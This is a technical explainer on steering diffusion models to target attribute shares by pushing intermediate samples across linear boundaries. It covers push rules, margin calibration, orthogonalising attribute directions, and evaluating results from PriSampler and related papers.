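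(√(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) − √ᾱ_{t−1} · √(1 − ᾱ_t) / √ᾱ_t) · Δε

At t = 500 on the usual schedule, the first term in the bracket is 0.959 and the second is 0.965. They nearly cancel, so a one-unit shift in the prediction moves the sample by about 0.005. Kwon and colleagues present this cancellation as a theorem and therefore alter the prediction only in the x̂_0 term, where the same shift moves the sample by 0.965, about 180 times as far.

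Shifting the prediction directly changed the attribute under this asymmetric rule, but the shift for one face distorted others. Shifts in h-space transferred better. Kwon and colleagues found one that made a single face smile, and it made other faces smile too. Doubling the shift strengthened the smile, reversing it removed the smile, and adding the shifts for two attributes changed both. The shift was also roughly the same at every step. These properties are useful for setting a share, because the owner wants a single vector that works in both directions on every sample in a batch. However, the evidence for them is mainly example images. The paper also includes a user study, in which 80 people preferred the method to an alternative that retrains the whole model, but it concerned the quality of edits and not how reliably they succeed across thousands of samples.

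Kwon and colleagues apply the shift at many steps, starting from t = T. They stop once the difference between the estimated clean image and the final one falls to 0.33 on LPIPS, a standard measure of perceptual difference. For drastic changes, such as turning a photograph into a cartoon, they continue longer. They then switch to plain deterministic denoising and add fresh noise near the end to improve quality.

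*Learning Common and Salient Generative Factors Between Two Image Datasets* (2025) confirms the cancellation for h-space, where a shift barely changes the image if both terms use the altered prediction. However, even movements of 0.005 can add up over hundreds of steps that all shift the same way, particularly if the shift is large.

A more accurate boundary does not guarantee a stronger edit. In BoundaryDiffusion, the smile boundary was more accurate in h-space than on x_t, but pushing x_t alone changed the face more than pushing h-space alone. Zhu and colleagues compared these edits using a single push at the mixing step, over the same range of strengths. Pushing in both spaces had the strongest effect, and they suggest that h-space may need pushes at several steps. A single push in h-space has less effect because their algorithm uses the altered prediction in both terms of the update,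 and the two changes largely cancel. Even on a shortened schedule of 40 steps, a one-unit change in the prediction at t = 500 moves the next sample by only about 0.14 units, while a push on x_t moves the sample by its full length.

The double push did slightly better than the trained h-space method of Kwon and colleagues on the same smile edits, with an FID of 63.1 against 68.4. Twenty evaluators choosing among three methods picked the double push for image quality 55.5% of the time and the h-space method 41.3% of the time. They picked the two almost equally often for how well the smile came out, at 46.9% and 44.9%.

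Later work questions how linear either space is. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) finds meaningful directions in x_t without labels by looking for small changes that produce large changes in h-space. In their follow-up, Park and colleagues compute these directions locally, around a given sample. If the best direction toward "male" varies from face to face, the single normal vector of an SVM is at best a good average. *RemEdit* (2026) argues that a curved geometry explains the stability of edits in h-space better than linearity does. Short pushes would look much the same under either account, though long ones might differ.

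For a first attempt, x_t is the simpler choice. It needs one boundary and one push, it doesn't require modifying the network's internals, and *PriSampler* reached its target shares there. H-space is worth the extra work if the boundary on x_t has poor held-out accuracy and the owner is able to push at many steps.

### Transformers have no narrowest layer

H-space exists because a U-Net compresses the image through a bottleneck. Transformers process an image as a sequence of patches and usually keep the same number of patches from the first layer to the last. In *Latent Space Editing in Transformer-Based Flow Matching*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a substitute for h-space in a U-ViT, a transformer with U-Net-style connections between its early and late layers. Shifts at the middle layer, the obvious candidate, produced poor images or changes unrelated to the original, which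 they attributed to the lack of compression. Shifts worked best at the beginning of the network, which they named u-space.

Hu and colleagues compute an attribute's direction as the difference between the average u-space activations of images with and without it, separately for each step. In a run of 100 steps, adding the "male" direction during the first 5 or 10 had too little effect, but adding it during the first 30 to 50 worked. Adding it at every step left nothing of the original face, which matters less to an owner generating new faces than to someone editing a photograph. Even adding it at every fifth step did not easily produce the change.

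*FluxSpace* (2025) describes an editing space for rectified flow models, a form of flow matching in which samples travel along nearly straight paths from noise to image. It derives edits from keywords instead of labelled samples and requires no training. Neither paper fits a hyperplane or sets an attribute's share, and u-space comes from one architecture, so an owner would have to test whether it works in another transformer. The intermediate sample x_t exists whatever the network's architecture, so a boundary can be fitted to it without a bottleneck.

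## Pushing a sample across the boundary

Once the owner has a boundary and a step, the push itself is one addition. *PriSampler* uses the rule

x′ = x + αn

where x is the intermediate sample at the chosen step and α is negative for a push away from the attribute. Hu (2023), in *Privacy Attacks and Protection in Generative Models*, a dissertation with a chapter on the method, gives pseudocode in which every sample goes both ways. The program makes one copy at x + αn and another at x − αn, and finishes both. If both pushes work, each starting noise produces one male face and one female face. The two probably share their pose and background, so a batch made this way may be less varied than its size suggests.

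### A fixed push or a fixed margin

The same α can be too small for one sample and too large for another. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the boundary was 3x + 4y − 25 = 0 and n was (0.6, 0.8). Adding 4n = (2.4, 3.2) moved the point (2, 1) from a signed distance of −3 to +1. The same push moves (0, 0) from −5 to −1, still on the wrong side, and moves (3, 3.5) from −0.4 to +3.6, much further than necessary.

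The owner can instead choose where each sample should land. A push of α adds exactly α to the signed distance, because w·n = ‖w‖. For the sample to land at a margin m, α must be m minus the old signed distance:

x′ = x + (m − signed distance)·n

| Sample | Signed distance | After a fixed push, α = 4 | Push needed to land at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −5 | −1 | 7 |
| (2, 1) | −3 | +1 | 5 |
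| (3, 3.5) | −0.4 | +3.6 | 2.4 |
| (6, 8) | +5 | +9 | −3 |

The last sample was already well inside the positive side, and the margin rule moves it back 3 units. An owner who only wants every sample at least m past the boundary can leave such samples unchanged. To push samples to the negative side, the owner replaces m with −m.

As a side effect, the margin rule leaves all pushed samples at the same signed distance from the boundary. If that distance tracks how masculine a face looks, the pushed faces will all look about equally masculine. The owner can restore the natural range by drawing m for each pushed sample at random from the signed distances of unpushed samples that finished male.

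InterFaceGAN gives the fixed rule, z + αn, but its code mostly follows the margin rule. In a copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the editing function takes a range of target distances, by default ten values from −3 to 3. It subtracts the current n·z from each target and moves the vector along n by the difference, leaving out the constant b. For one kind of StyleGAN input, which has a separate vector for each layer, the function skips the subtraction and applies a fixed push.

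Zhu and colleagues give the BoundaryDiffusion update as x′ = x + ζ·d(n, x), where d(n, x) = n·x is the signed distance to the boundary and ζ is the editing strength. This adds a number to a vector. Numerical software would typically add that number to every pixel value, which changes the image's brightness, so the formula needs a factor of n. Even with that factor, the update multiplies the signed distance by 1 + ζ, so a positive ζ would move every sample deeper into its own side, and only a ζ below −1 would move it across the boundary.

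The algorithm in Zhu and colleagues' appendix lists target distances from −ζ to ζ and subtracts n·x from each, as the margin rule requires, but it then moves the sample by the original distances, so the push is fixed. The two versions differ by n·x, which is probably small next to the strengths of up to 150 that they show. A reimplementation should use the margin rule and include b.

### How large the pushes are

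Hu lists the push strengths for models whose training data were between 10% and 50% male. The target share was 50% in every case.

| Sampler | Model | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | DDPM | 150 | 150 | 150 | 140 | 140 |
| Stochastic | VPSDE | 220 | 150 | 170 | 150 | 140 |
| Stochastic | SMLD | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Stochastic | VESDE | 25 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
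| Deterministic | DDPM | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Deterministic | VPSDE | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Under the stochastic sampler, the strength was higher at a real share of 10% than at 50% for three of the four models. This may be because, when few samples are male, most start further from the boundary on the negative side, so a fixed push has to be long enough to move them across.

To judge these numbers, compare them with the length of a sample. Pure noise at 64 × 64 pixels is about 111 units long, give or take two or three, and nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. If n has unit length, the push therefore adds to the sample's length as the second side of a right triangle does:

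‖x′‖ ≈ √(‖x‖² + α²)

For α = 50 this gives a length of 122, an increase of 10%. For α = 150 the length is 187, an increase of 68%, and for α = 220 it more than doubles.

*PriSampler* pushes its DDPM samples near t = 300, where samples of this size are only about 95 units long, so the increase is larger. A push of 150 would raise the length to 177. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, the noising formula almost never produces a sample much longer than 111 at any step, so the denoiser was not trained on samples this long. Shrinking the pushed sample back to its old length would not solve the problem, because it would also shrink the image content by almost half.

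All this assumes that n has unit length, which neither *PriSampler* nor the dissertation states. If Hu and Pang had used w itself as the direction, α = 150 would have moved a sample only about 14 units and lengthened pure noise by less than 1%. This estimate comes from the gap between the SVM's training groups, which is 2/‖w‖ when the SVM separates them perfectly. With 100 training samples of this size, noise alone would produce a gap of roughly 22 units, so ‖w‖ would be about 0.09.

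The vector n probably has unit length, because *PriSampler*'s formula for handling two attributes at once removes the overlap between their directions only for unit vectors, and InterFaceGAN's code normalises its boundaries. Anyone reusing the published strengths should therefore normalise n first and treat those strengths as a starting point for tuning.

A push of 150 is also far longer than theory would suggest. Return to the toy model with two groups 4 units apart, and place the boundary where a sample is equally likely to finish on either side. Under a stochastic sampler, a sample at signed distance m then finishes on the positive side with probability

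1/(1 + e^(−√ᾱ_t·Δ·m))

At t = 300 this is 78% for m = 0.5, 93% for m = 1 and 99.4% for m = 2, so moving a sample two units past the boundary should be enough.

A poorly estimated normal vector could explain the difference. With 100 training samples of 64 × 64 images and groups 4 units apart, only about 18% of a push along the fitted n goes in the true direction. A push of 50 would move a sample 9 units toward "male" and 49 units sideways. The sideways part is about 0.44 per coordinate, less than the 0.78 of noise that a sample at t = 300 already contains, and the denoiser can remove much of it. With α = 150, the sideways part is 1.33 per coordinate, well above the noise expected at that step. If this explanation is right, training the SVM on more samples would allow a much shorter push, but Hu and Pang did not test this.

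### The distance effect

Shen and colleagues noticed that edits in GANs work well only near the boundary. As they moved a vector further toward "male" or "female", the face stayed recognisable at first, then became a different person's. They named this the distance effect and put the threshold at 5 units.

The threshold follows from how close noise lies to any hyperplane through the origin. The chance that a noise vector is more than 5 units from a given hyperplane of this kind is less than one in a million, so the GAN almost never received such a vector in training. The chance is the same in 12,288 dimensions as in the GAN's 512.

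The limit of 5 does not apply directly to a diffusion model. At t = 300 a sample also contains image content, which can vary by more than a unit along n. Unlike a GAN, the model also has hundreds of steps left to correct the sample. Diffusion models still have a limit. Zhu and colleagues show examples of faces distorted by pushing too far along their eyeglasses and age directions.

A related problem, called the "distance effect", occurs with inverted photographs, whose vectors are shorter than fresh noise even at t = 1,000 (about 95 units against 111). Under the deterministic sampler, small changes to these short vectors often led to badly distorted images, while changes to fresh noise gave smooth transitions. An owner who generates new samples avoids this problem because the samples start at the right length.

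Long pushes can also change other attributes before the image visibly breaks. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) scaled up the smile direction that Kwon and colleagues had learned in h-space. As the smile grew stronger, the person's identity, hairstyle and apparent gender also changed. *CASL* suggests that the direction mixes several attributes, whose effects are slight in small edits and obvious in large ones.

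To measure this, they divided the average change in a classifier's score for the intended attribute by the average change in its scores for unrelated ones. On smiling, BoundaryDiffusion scored 1.23, Kwon and colleagues' method 3.20, and their own method 4.47. BoundaryDiffusion therefore changed the smile score only 23% more than the average unrelated score. The results varied widely between images. BoundaryDiffusion also preserved the person's identity better than Kwon and colleagues' method. For an owner setting a share, the safest choice is the shortest push that reliably changes the attribute, because a longer one may shift the shares of other attributes.

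### Fresh noise can repair a sample or undo the push

After a push, the samples no longer follow the distribution for their step. *The Blessing of Randomness* (2023) points out that the finished images will then generally not follow the data distribution either. The sampler affects how much of the mismatch remains. An ideal deterministic sampler is a reversible map, so it preserves the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A stochastic sampler can reduce the divergence and never increases it. The paper favours stochastic samplers for image editing.

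*Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) describes a stochastic sampler as a deterministic one combined with Langevin diffusion, a random process that drives each sample toward the right distribution for its noise level. This corrects errors from earlier steps.

Fresh noise moves samples back toward the model's own distribution, in which, for example, 30% of the faces are male. It therefore works against the owner's attempt to push a whole batch to the male side, just as it works against distortion. The method can still succeed because the noise corrects distortion faster than it restores the original share of male faces. In the toy model at t = 300, the stochastic sampler leaves only about 1% of a stray shift in a direction where real images hardly vary. Yet 96% of the samples placed at the centre of the male group finish in that group, because a sample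 has to cross a sparsely populated region to leave it.

*PriSampler*'s stochastic sampler normally alternates between a predictor, which takes a denoising step, and a corrector, which uses Langevin diffusion to adjust the sample without changing its noise level. From the push onward, Hu runs only the predictor so that the corrector doesn't change the direction of sampling. The predictor still adds noise, which may partly explain why the DDPM needed a strength of 140 to 150 with the stochastic sampler but only 50 with the deterministic one, although the pushes came at different points in the run.

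A deterministic sampler preserves more of the push, including any damage it did. Adding noise during sampling can repair some of that damage, but it also makes the push less reliable. If the finished images look distorted, the owner can first try a shorter push and then add some noise back by setting η between 0 and 1.

### A push as one step of classifier guidance

Classifier guidance is an older way of steering a diffusion model toward a label. As Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, set out, it rests on the identity

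∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The first term on the right is the score, the direction in which noisy samples become more probable. It comes from the diffusion network's noise prediction. The second term comes from a classifier trained on noisy images. At every denoising step, the sampler moves the sample slightly in the direction that makes the label y more probable.

Suppose the classifier is logistic, so that it gives the attribute a probability of σ(w·x + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and has nothing to do with the noise scale σ_t. The derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u), so the chain rule gives

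∇ log p(attribute | x) = (1 − σ(w·x + b))·w

The gradient always points along w, which is the direction of n, so a push along n is one large guidance step. Only the gradient's length changes, from almost ‖w‖ far on the wrong side of the boundary to almost zero far on the correct side.

In the two-dimensional example, the point (2, 1) has w·x + b = −15, so the factor 1 − σ is almost 1 and the gradient is about (3, 4). A step of size 0.8 adds (2.4, 3.2), the same as the push with α = 4. The same step size moves (3, 3.5) by 3.5 units and leaves (6, 8) where it is. Guidance therefore barely moves samples that are already well across the boundary, while a fixed push moves every sample equally far. A step to reduce the SVM's own penalty, max(0, 1 − (w·x + b)), moves every sample with w·x + b below 1 by the same amount and leaves the rest where they are.

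Guidance differs mainly in that it takes small steps throughout the run, using a classifier that accounts for the current noise level, and the denoiser can correct the sample between steps. With an exact classifier and small enough steps, guidance would produce the full natural variety of faces with the attribute, which a single push is not guaranteed to do. An owner could get closer to guidance by replacing one push of 150 with, for example, ten pushes of 15 at successive saved steps, each with its own boundary.

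Guidance can also fail even when the classifier's score is good. Shen, Jiang and colleagues steered an image model toward the class "indigo bird" with a ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs. In one failed run, the classifier's loss still became low. They attribute this to adversarial gradients, which make small changes to the input that greatly affect the classifier's output without producing the intended change in the image. Classifiers trained on noisy images were less prone to this, and their gradients looked more like the target class.

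Moving an intermediate sample by α along n raises w·x + b by α‖w‖, whether or not the finished face looks any more male. The owner should therefore label the finished samples from a trial batch, use those labels to tune m or α, and record the success rates s₊ and s₋ for pushes in each direction.

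## Setting the share for one attribute or several

The success rates s₊ and s₋ tell the owner how many samples to push each way. Suppose the owner pushes a fraction q of the batch to the positive side and the rest to the negative side. The samples that finish with the attribute are the successful positive pushes and the failed negative ones, so

share = q·s₊ + (1 − q)(1 − s₋)

Setting this equal to the target γ and solving for q gives

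q = (γ + s₋ − 1) / (s₊ + s₋ − 1)

With s₊ = 0.95, s₋ = 0.98 and γ = 0.5, q is 0.48/0.93 = 0.516. Pushing half the batch each way would give a share of 48.5%. With these rates, the owner can reach only shares from 2% (q = 0) to 95% (q = 1). *Debias Anything* (2026) warns that a mechanism able to set a share to one half can also set it to zero. A boundary push can't lower the share below 1 − s₋, but 2% is close enough to zero for the warning to apply.

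The owner should fix the number of samples pushed in each direction instead of choosing each sample's direction by a weighted random draw. In a batch of 500, random draws would make the share vary by about 2.2 percentage points (one standard deviation), and fixed numbers reduce this to 0.8. The success rates are estimated from trial pushes, and with 1,000 trials in each direction, their uncertainty adds about 0.4 points.

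A share of 50% is weak evidence that the pushes work. At q = 0.5 the formula becomes 0.5 + (s₊ − s₋)/2, so failures cancel if they are equally common in both directions. If 30% of pushes failed each way, the share would still be 50%, but an owner who wanted 80% and set q = 0.8 would get 62%. For yes-or-no attributes, *PriSampler* aims only at 50%, and with the stochastic sampler Hu and Pang adjusted the push until the share matched the target. We therefore can't infer s₊ and s₋ from their shares, and an owner needs both values to reach any other target.

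### Which samples to push

*PriSampler* pushes every sample, including those already on the desired side of the decision boundary. Raising the share of "male" samples from 30% to 50% only requires moving 20% of the batch from "not male" to "male".

To do this, the owner has to pick samples that would otherwise finish without the attribute, and the boundary predicts this imperfectly. Let p be the share without any pushing, f the fraction of the batch that the owner pushes, and r the fraction of those picked that would have finished male anyway. The new share is p + f·(s₊ − r), where s₊ is now the success rate among the picked samples, so

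f = (γ − p) / (s₊ − r)

For p = 0.30, γ = 0.5, s₊ = 0.95 and r = 0.10, f is 23.5%. The value of p has to be the attribute's share in the model's output, not in the training data. *PriSampler*'s deterministic sampler produced only 25.0% male faces from training data with 30%, and pushing 23.5% of that output would have raised the male share to 45%, short of the 50% target.

A third option is to shift all samples by the same small amount, just far enough for half of them to cross the boundary. The table compares the three options for two groups whose centres lie 4 units apart at the step of the push. Each group has a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary runs halfway between them. Pushed samples land 2 units past the boundary, and the surplus consists of the samples nearest to it.

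| From 30% to 50% | Samples moved | Samples that change sides | Samples left within 0.5 units of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push half the batch each way | 100% | 50% | none |
| Push only the surplus | about 20% | about 20% | 2.5% |
| Shift every sample equally | 100% | about 20% | 23% |

Without any intervention, 6% of the samples would lie that close to the boundary. The equal shift is only 1.4 units, but it moves the larger group onto the boundary, so many of the finished faces may be neither clearly male nor clearly female. The share also becomes more sensitive to errors in the boundary's position. An error of 0.1 units changes the share by 2.4 points, compared with 0.5 before the shift. An equal shift makes more sense for an attribute without two distinct groups, such as the brightness of a photograph.

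Experimental evidence supports pushing the samples nearest to the boundary. In *Balancing Act*, Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) sorted faces that would have come out female into four groups by distance from a gender classifier's boundary, then used classifier guidance to turn them male. The two nearest groups converted well, but the two furthest came out distorted and had a worse FID against real photographs of men.

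They then compared two ways of balancing a generator of celebrity faces. The first assigned each sample a gender at random, as *PriSampler* does, but used guidance instead of a push to reach it. The second predicted the gender share of the whole batch in h-space and guided the batch toward the target, so the samples that were easiest to convert changed the most. Converting their discrepancy score to percentage points puts the output about 12.6 points from an even split without guidance, 8.0 with preset genders and 3.5 with batch guidance. The two methods produced images of similar quality for gender (an FID of 51.5 against 50.3) but not for eyeglasses (57.6 against 51.8). Batches of 50 or more worked about equally well, while batches of two doubled the discrepancy.

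Taking only the samples nearest the boundary removes the least feminine-looking women from the female group, so the women who remain look more uniformly feminine than the model's women normally do. The scores above don't measure this effect. In the example, the remaining women's average moves away from the boundary by about half a standard deviation. Picking the surplus at random avoids this but requires longer pushes, which raise the risk of distortion.

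*Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) has a correction that would, in theory, avoid both problems. It estimates the model's share p by classifying 10,000 generated faces, and at each step adds the gradient of

log( P(male | x) / 2p + P(not male | x) / 2(1 − p) )

With an exact classifier, this gives equal numbers of men and women and leaves the variety within each group unchanged. The gradient is close to zero for faces classified with high confidence, so the correction acts mostly on those classified with low confidence. In practice, the classifier is trained on clean images but applied to the estimate x̂_0, which is crude early in the run.

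*Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (Luan, Ng and Ling, 2026) explicitly aims to keep movement small. It adds an adjustable nudge to every sample at every step of a deterministic sampler, then optimises the nudges to minimise the mismatch between the batch's shares and the target plus a penalty on the nudges' squared size. Because the mismatch depends only on the batch as a whole, the optimisation can leave alone any samples that would need large nudges. The optimisation needs repeated forward and backward passes through the entire sampling run, whereas a boundary push needs one addition.

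### Attributes with more than two values

For an attribute with k possible values, *PriSampler* sets the target share of each value to γ = 1/k, which is 50% for a binary attribute and 20% for one with five values. Equal shares remain the usual choice, and *EquiSteer* (2026) also gives each value the same probability.

But 1/k depends on how the owner divides the attribute. If the owner splits age at 30, half the output will be under 30, but adding a second cut at 60 reduces that share to a third. *Debias Anything* acknowledges that its method can enforce a distribution but cannot determine which one is fair, and the formulas above likewise work for any γ in the reachable range.

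A hyperplane has only two sides, so an attribute with k values needs k boundaries, each separating one value from all the rest. The owner pushes samples only to the positive side of a boundary, which should give them that boundary's value. A sample pushed to the negative side of "divorced" could end up married, widowed or never married.

Calibration works as before, with a table of outcomes in place of two success rates. If M_ij is the fraction of samples pushed toward value i that finish with value j, the share of value j is the sum of q_i·M_ij over all i. Setting these sums equal to the targets gives k equations for the k fractions q_i. Suppose the attribute is hair colour and trial pushes turn out like this:

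| Pushed toward | Finish black | Finish brown | Finish blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Brown | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Blond | 2% | 8% | 90% |

Pushing a third of the batch toward each hair color would give 34% black, 32% brown and 34% blond. To get exact thirds, the owner pushes 35.2% of the batch toward brown and 32.4% toward each of the others. If the solution contains a negative q_i, these boundaries cannot produce the target shares.

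*PriSampler* handles numeric attributes by dividing them into ranges and treating each range as a value. Two ranges work like any binary attribute. With three or more, a one-against-rest boundary can't isolate a middle range if the attribute varies steadily along one direction. A middle age range, for example, would lie in a slab between two parallel planes, with younger faces on one side and older ones on the other, and no single hyperplane separates the slab from both. The owner can instead fit a boundary at each cut and choose each push so that the sample lands between the two boundaries of the target range.

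Parihar and colleagues tested a three-way split of age into under 20, 20 to 60, and over 60. The scores they report are identical to those in their table for balancing gender and race together, where some of them belong to other methods, so they don't show whether the age split worked.

Ranges also don't control the distribution within each range. Half the faces could be under 30, but nearly all of that half could be 28 or 29. *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching* (2026) instead sets a continuous target, portraits of men with ages spread evenly from 40 to 79. The nearest equivalent with a linear boundary is to pick each sample's target signed distance from the boundary at random within a chosen range. This works only to the extent that signed distance tracks age.

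### Moving one attribute without the other

When the owner controls two attributes, a push for one can disturb the other. Let n₁ and n₂ be their unit normal vectors. A push of α along n₂ changes the signed distance for the first attribute by α·(n₂·n₁), which is zero only if the vectors are perpendicular. The remedy, which *PriSampler* takes from Shen and colleagues, is to subtract from n₂ the part that points along n₁:

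n₂′ = n₂ − (n₂·n₁)n₁

Multiplying both sides by n₁ confirms the result. Since n₁·n₁ = 1, n₂′·n₁ = n₂·n₁ − n₂·n₁ = 0.

Suppose the direction for "male" is n₁ = (1, 0) and the direction for "older" is n₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, so a push of 10 along n₂ makes a face 10 units older but also 6 units more male. Subtracting 0.6·n₁ from n₂ leaves n₂′ = (0, 0.8). A push of 10·n₂′ = (0, 8) does not change "male", but it makes the face only 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 units older.

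The push has become weaker because n₂′ is shorter than n₂ and points partly away from it. Writing c for n₂·n₁, each unit of n₂′ adds only 1 − c² to the second signed distance, so the owner has to divide the intended change by 1 − c². In this example, adding 10/0.64 = 15.6 times n₂′, or (0, 12.5), makes the face exactly 10 units older. Stretching n₂′ to unit length instead would give a push of (0, 10), which adds only 8. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) includes the division in its formula for GANs, but *PriSampler* leaves it out. At the cosine of 0.49 that Shen and colleagues measured between age and gender, leaving it out weakens the push by 24%.

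*PriSampler* also pushes first along the unmodified n₁ and then along n₂′, so the first push changes the second attribute too. Suppose both pushes have strength 50 and c = 0.49. The first push changes the second signed distance by 24.5 and the second changes it by 38. The total change is 62.5 if both changes have the same sign, but only 13.5 if they have opposite signs. The owner can avoid this imbalance by measuring the second signed distance again after the first push and sizing the second push to reach the intended margin.

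With three attributes, n₃ has to be perpendicular to both of the others. The owner can do this by scaling n₂′ to unit length, then subtracting n₃'s overlaps with n₁ and n₂′. Subtracting the overlap with n₁ and then with n₂ works only if n₁ and n₂ are already perpendicular.

Orthogonalisation can fail in several ways:

- If the vectors are nearly parallel, little of n₂ survives the subtraction. At c = 0.9 the rescaled push is 2.3 times as long as the original, and at c = 0.99 it is 7 times as long.
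- If one direction contains the other attribute yet is already perpendicular to its normal vector, there is nothing to subtract. This happened with age and eyeglasses in StyleGAN.
- The formula makes the fitted vectors perpendicular, but if the owner fitted them to too few samples, the true directions may still overlap.
- The right boundary for one attribute may depend on the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues noticed that the men labelled "young" in CelebA look much older than the women labelled "young". When they fitted separate hyperplanes for men and women, classifiers trained on the resulting images treated the sexes more equally. The gap in how often these classifiers missed an attribute fell from 21.4 to 17.2 points for attributes whose labels depend on gender, and only from 13.9 to 13.1 for the rest.

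### The test on gender and age

Hu and Pang tried the two-attribute procedure on two models, each trained on 1,000 CelebA faces, of which 30% were male and 79.4% young. The target was 50% for each attribute.

| Sampler | Model | Male | Young | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | DDPM | 51.0% | 57.4% | 48.7 |
| Stochastic | VPSDE | 51.6% | 54.2% | 46.0 |
| Deterministic | DDPM | 50.5% | 52.3% | 40.3 |
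| Deterministic | VPSDE | 52.7% | 52.3% | 42.3 |

The average error was 3.55 points with the stochastic sampler and 1.97 with the deterministic one, compared with less than one point when *PriSampler* controlled gender alone. The stochastic shares come from only 500 images each, so chance could explain an error of 2 points and perhaps of 4, but hardly the DDPM's 7.4-point error on age. The deterministic shares come from 50,000 images, so chance explains very little of their errors.

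Hu and Pang suggest that a hyperplane can't separate gender and age cleanly because the two are entangled in images. The "young" labels may contribute because they depend on gender, so turning a woman into a man of the same apparent age can change the label. The uneven pushes described above may also contribute, if gender came first. Because men in CelebA tend to be older, the pushes would conflict for young men and older women.

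Calibration could have removed much of the error in the age share without changing the boundaries. If half the samples were pushed each way, a 57.4% share of "young" means that pushes toward "young" succeeded 14.8 percentage points more often than pushes away from it. If the success rates were, for example, 98% and 83.2%, the owner could get an even split by pushing 41% of the batch toward "young" instead of 50%.

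### Balancing the combinations

A batch can have a 50% share of each attribute without having balanced combinations. For example, a batch of young women and older men in equal numbers is half male and half young but contains no young men or older women. Hu and Pang report only the separate shares, so their test does not show whether the four combinations were balanced.

Pushes that fail at different rates can produce this kind of hidden imbalance. Suppose the owner pushes a quarter of the batch toward each combination, and 30% of the intended young men come out older while 30% of the intended older women come out young. All other pushes succeed. The errors cancel in the separate shares, so exactly half the people are men and exactly half are young, but the batch contains 17.5% young men, 32.5% older men, 32.5% young women and 17.5% older women.

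The owner can avoid this by treating the combinations as a single attribute with four values, each with a target of 25%, and calibrating with a four-by-four table of outcomes. The pushes still use n₁ and n₂′, and the owner can again move only the surplus. If a model produced 28% men and 79.4% young faces, and the two were independent, 57.2% of its output would be young women. To reach the 25% target, the owner would move 32.2% of the batch out of that group, and more than half of those samples would have to change both gender and age.

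Each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations, and the rare ones supply few samples for fitting and testing. Parihar and colleagues used their batch guidance to balance combinations directly. It removed about two thirds of the discrepancy in the unguided output for gender with race and for gender with eyeglasses, but less than half for all eight combinations of the three attributes. *LightFair* (2025) trains separate gender and race corrections for a text-to-image model, loads both at once, and checks all six combinations of two genders and three races. *PriSampler*'s experiment lacks this kind of test.

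Attributes that the owner didn't mean to control can also change. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) balanced eight attributes one at a time in Stable Diffusion's pictures of 26 occupations. In over 29% of cases, the correction worsened the balance of another attribute.

When the share of one attribute changes, some change in the attributes correlated with it is unavoidable, and the model's owner can calculate that part in advance. If 12% of a model's men and 3% of its women wear eyeglasses, raising the share of men from 30% to 50% should raise the share of people with eyeglasses from 5.7% to 7.5%. If the share in the finished batch is 11%, the extra 3.5 points probably come from pushing samples along the "male" direction, and it is worth trying to make that direction perpendicular to the "eyeglasses" direction.

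## Checking the result on image generators

The largest test of the method on images is the gender experiment in *PriSampler*. Hu and Pang shrank CelebA faces to 64 × 64 pixels and built training sets in which 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the people were men. They trained four kinds of diffusion model for each percentage, 20 models in all, using 1,000 photographs for DDPM and VPSDE and 50,000 for SMLD and VESDE. The target was always 50% men. They tested all 20 models with the stochastic sampler, and the DDPM and VPSDE models also with the deterministic one, which does not support SMLD or VESDE.

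The shares were close to the target, missing it by an average of 0.75 percentage points with the stochastic sampler and 0.64 with the deterministic one. Even the models trained on data with 10% men came close. The push raised the DDPM's share of men from 10.0% to 48.4% with the stochastic sampler, and from 7.05% to 48.25% with the deterministic one. The 48.25% was the largest miss in the experiment.

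### How much of the error is chance

Because the stochastic sampler is slow, Hu and Pang counted men in only 500 images per model, against 50,000 with the deterministic sampler. With independent draws, the standard deviation of the counted share is √(0.5 × 0.5/n) for n images, which is 2.2 points for 500 images, as given earlier, and 0.2 points for 50,000. A perfectly balanced generator would then miss 50% by about 1.8 points on average in a count of 500. The reported error of 0.75 points is less than half of that, which is too small for independent draws.

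Pushing a fixed number of samples each way would explain it. With a success rate of 95% in both directions, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point and the average miss to 0.8. The results for small batches also fit this explanation. With the deterministic sampler, Hu and Pang got a share close to 50% even in batches as small as 50 images, where independent draws would have a standard deviation of 7 points.

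Hu and Pang's tuning of the stochastic pushes would also explain it, since they describe no separate batch for the final measurement. Suppose an owner tries ten settings, each with a true share of 53%, and measures each share on 500 images with a standard deviation of 1 point. The measured share closest to the 50% target will typically be about 51.5%, so the reported error is half the true one. To avoid this, the owner should choose α and t on one batch, then generate a new batch from fresh noise and report its share, whatever it turns out to be.

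The deterministic results are more convincing because all ten models used the same push strength and step. With 50,000 images, their errors are small but unlikely to be due to chance. If half the images were pushed in each direction, a share of 48.25% means that pushes toward "male" succeeded 3.5 points less often than pushes away from it. The gap was smaller for the other nine models.

### What the push costs in image quality

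FID compares two sets of images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs. Each image becomes a list of 2,048 features, and each set of images is reduced to the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features. With r for the reference images and g for the generated ones, the formula, as given by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, is

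FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½)

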